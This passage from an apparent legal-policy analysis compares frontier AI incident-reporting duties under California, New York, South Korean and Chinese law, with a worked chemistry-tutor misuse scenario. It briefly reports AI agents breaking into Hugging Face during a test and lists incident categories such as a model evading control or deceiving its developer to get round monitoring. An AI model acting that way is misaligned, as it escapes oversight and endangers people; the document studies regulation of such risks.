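Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to report.

### Which incidents they must report

Both states use the same list of four "critical safety incidents":

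- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, after a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
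- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list omits much of the misuse that resellers look for. In the earlier example, a thief used a stolen Bedrock key to wreck a water supplier's control system, and Anthropic had two days to report it to the EU's AI Office. In California, Anthropic would probably have nothing to report, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, because a human directed the attack. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision.

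The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred. So if a developer learns that a user is about to release a chemical weapon, neither law clearly requires it to warn anyone.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking part in a test. In August OpenAI asked California to widen the law, which the company had once opposed. The proposed change, as described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security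 and expose its confidential information. This would cover a case like the one at Hugging Face, but the duty would still fall only on developers.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters, including cloud companies, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Because this duty concerned training, it would not have applied to resellers of finished models. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the author of both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake.

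### Resellers, gateways and integrators

Neither law imposes duties on an intermediary unless it has trained a frontier model itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reaches the same conclusion about New York's act, which does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

Some resellers also develop frontier models, but that makes little difference to their duties for the models they resell. A developer has to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Assuming that Gemini exceeds the compute threshold, Google must report a critical incident involving Gemini. The natural reading is that Google need not report a similar incident that its staff see with Claude on Google Cloud, because Claude is Anthropic's model. Amazon's investment in Anthropic doesn't make it responsible for reporting incidents with Claude on Bedrock either, because common control matters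 only when adding up revenue, and a minority investment doesn't normally amount to control.

It is less clear whether a firm that fine-tunes a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. The operations that count towards the 10²⁶ threshold include the original training as well as later modifications, so a regulator could argue that the firm inherits the whole total. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The firm in the earlier fine-tuning example used only about one 830,000th of it, so it would be odd to call it one.

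The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering integrators. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it could have covered a company that spent at least $5 million on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs. The amendments removed that spending threshold.

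Read literally, one clause in the amended act could still expose a cloud company to penalties for a developer's lapsed filing. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office, naming their owners and contacts. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model partly in New York without a current filing. On this reading, if Anthropic let its statement lapse for 30 days while a reseller ran Claude in a New York data centre, the reseller could owe $30,000. The better reading is that only the company that had to file can be penalised, since the clause refers to filings "as required by this section".

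New York's office could also use regulations to ask for more information, including what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking authority broad. But if the office used that authority to make resellers report, the resellers could object that the legislature gave duties only to developers.

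#### What only the reseller has seen

Under California's SB 53, a developer does not have to report an incident that only its reseller knows about. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not require the developer to collect evidence from the companies that sell its model.

New York's wording is slightly more ambiguous. The 72 hours can start "from a determination" that an incident has occurred, but the law doesn't specify who must make it. A reseller's security team might make one long before the developer hears of the incident. However, the governor's signing memo, reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, describes developers reporting within 72 hours of their own determination, and a developer can hardly report an incident it hasn't been told about.

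The governor also proposed that when an unaffiliated company had modified the model, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. The amended act does not include this provision, but it does allow a large developer to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm.

California could argue in two ways that a developer's duties extend to incidents its reseller knows about. First, a developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. If Anthropic promised in its framework to obtain incident reports from AWS and then failed to do so, California could fine it for breaking the framework. Second, AWS's staff review Fable traffic because Anthropic requires it, so California's attorney general might claim that they act as Anthropic's agents and that their knowledge counts as Anthropic's. That claim would be weak, since AWS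 controls the review and does not share the text.

A reseller may report voluntarily, because California and New York both accept reports from members of the public. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public, including a detailed warning from a reseller such as AWS.

### Washington has not overridden the states

No federal statute had overridden California's or New York's law by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

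In June, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a draft federal framework that would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes these as laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 would obviously be one of them. A state law about how resellers monitor their customers might survive because it doesn't target development, so the draft could push states towards regulating resellers, which they have so far left alone.

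Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Four days after that report, Newsom still complained of "inaction by Congress" in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, though they could lead to a federal standard.

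SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. The contract exception does not mention resellers, so a conflict with the Pentagon's contract with Palantir would not release Anthropic from its duties under SB 53.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September, Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models and systems for safety risks. An integrator's product is a system, so these reviews could extend further along the chain than SB 53 does. In November, he announced further steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

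### South Korea: developing AI or offering products that use it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI and safety duties for frontier models (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). High-impact uses include assessing school pupils, according to CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

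The Act regulates "AI business operators", which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* divides into two groups. An AI *development* business operator develops AI and provides it to others. An AI *utilization* business operator offers products or services that incorporate it.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) points out that these groups don't match the EU's providers and deployers. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on Claude is a provider in the EU but a utilization operator in South Korea, because the AI inside the tool came from another company. An employer that only uses the tool is a deployer in the EU but normally a "user" in South Korea, whom the Act protects.

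Resellers and commercial gateways such as OpenRouter probably also count as utilization operators, since selling access to another company's model is a service that uses AI. A hospital that runs LiteLLM only for its own staff has a good argument that it offers no product to anyone.

Both kinds of operator must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, according to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan. The International Trade Administration (2025), the US government's export agency, also lists risk assessment and the appointment of a local representative as duties. An American developer may therefore need a representative in South Korea even if all its Korean customers come through a cloud platform.

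The safety duties in South Korea's Act apply to systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government set at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Operators must identify and reduce risks, and maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They submit the results to the science ministry, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Fines are small, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

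Covering more of the chain has also caused confusion. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, gives the example of diagnostic software for medical scans. One company writes the software, another builds it into a scanner, a hospital buys the scanner, a doctor reads the result and a patient is affected by it. DIGITIMES found no clear answer to which of them was the "user", and warned that applying the law as written could lead to contract disputes.

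The ministry has since used its rulemaking power to adjust which operators and users the high-impact rules cover, according to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026). Under a 2025 draft of the implementing decree, a utilization operator could rely on the developer's compliance with those rules if it had not significantly changed the system. This would help integrators that only add a filter, but not those that rebuild the product around the model.

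### China: filing the model, registering the app

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that use generative AI only internally. A "provider" is anyone who uses the technology to offer such a service, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model.

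In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, manages a lighter procedure for integrators whose apps call a model that has already been filed. They register the app with their local cyberspace office, then display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on the product page. By the end of 2024, providers had filed 302 services with the national regulator, and local offices had registered 105 apps or features built on filed models.

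In China, an integrator that retrains the model generally needs a full filing, because the authorities haven't assessed the altered version. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there, so building a public app on Claude or GPT isn't practical. A typical integrator would use a filed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen.

The provider is responsible for the content as if it had produced it. When it finds illegal output, it must stop generating and distributing the material, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the violation.

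China's cybersecurity standards committee also set numerical standards for filtering, in a technical document it published in February 2024. A service had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nothing comparable. The 5% limit is generous, since at that rate a service would wrongly block 50,000 of every million acceptable requests, but under it overblocking at least counts as a fault.

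The categories of content forbidden in China include not only violence and weapons but also material that the government regards as undermining state power or national unity. An integrator there therefore adds political censorship to the model, and the reporting duty can make it inform on its own users.

### One failed filter under four laws

Suppose an integrator buys access to a frontier model through a cloud reseller and uses it to build a chemistry tutor, which it sells to the public. On 1 March 2027, a faulty update disables the integrator's filter. On 3 March, the reseller's staff review flagged traffic and confirm that someone has used the app to get expert help with a chemical weapon. They suspend the integrator's access but tell nobody else. On 10 March, the user releases the weapon and seriously injures 60 people. The reseller first contacts the model's developer on 20 March.

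| | Reseller | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No duty | No duty | Report by 4 April |
| New York | No duty | No duty | Report by 23 March |
| South Korea | Probably a regulated operator, but no fixed deadline for a report | Must tell users that the app uses AI; no fixed deadline for a report | Must manage risks and respond to incidents; no fixed deadline for a report |
| China, with a Chinese model | Probably must act and report | Must correct the fault, act against the user and report | Must act and report if it runs a public service and discovers the misuse there |

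New York would receive its report 20 days after the reseller confirmed the misuse, and California 32 days after. If the developer learned on 20 March that the user still had some of the weapon, it would have to alert the police or another authority within 24 hours. If the suspension had stopped the attack, neither state would have required a report, even though the same filter might be protecting other customers.

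In South Korea, the filter's failure could be evidence that the integrator had managed its risks badly, especially if its app counted as high-impact. The integrator would not have to notify the government by a set deadline.

The integrator's position is toughest in China. It has to report once it discovers the misuse, and the suspension gives it a strong reason to investigate. The reseller's duty depends on whether selling an API to businesses counts as a service to the public. The definition of a provider suggests that it does but does not settle the question. If the failure were also a serious cybersecurity incident, separate rules in force since November 2025 would give most network operators four hours to report it. Under those rules, operators must also have contracts that require their security and maintenance suppliers to tell them about incidents they detect, which is close to the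 duty missing from the American laws.

### Developer-only or chain-wide duties

Limiting the duties to developers keeps the law simple. Few companies have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator can identify most of them without knowing anything about their customers. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. AEI argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, which only the company that built and tested the model can write with much authority.

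Developers can also do more with what they learn. A reseller that discovers a new jailbreak can block it on its own platform, but the developer can change the model or its classifiers for everyone. A broad reporting duty could also overwhelm the authorities with false alarms. If resellers had to report every flag in the earlier example of a million requests, the state would receive about 250 false alarms for each useful report, and many would contain clients' private information.

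The argument for including intermediaries is that they can hold evidence the developer lacks. Anthropic no longer receives the text that AWS keeps from Fable customers, and under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards its staff cannot read the customer's record. When developers see less, regulators can learn less through a law that covers only developers. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53, and says California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

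Intermediaries also cause failures that a developer cannot explain. The developer of the model behind the chemistry tutor would not know about the faulty update. New York lets the developer blame the integrator but does not require the integrator to tell the state what went wrong.

A legislature can address the worries about small companies and false alarms by limiting the duty. It could apply California's $500 million revenue threshold to resellers, which would cover AWS, Microsoft and Google but exempt a 200-person integrator. It could require resellers to notify the developer only after a person had confirmed serious misuse, and to leave the customer's text out of the notice. Integrators below the threshold would only have to answer the developer's questions after an incident.

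With a 24-hour deadline, the developer in the example would have known about the weapon by 4 March, six days before the attack. But nothing that had happened by then met either state's definition of a "critical safety incident". Extending the laws to resellers would therefore achieve little unless the states also required companies to report a serious danger before anyone was hurt.
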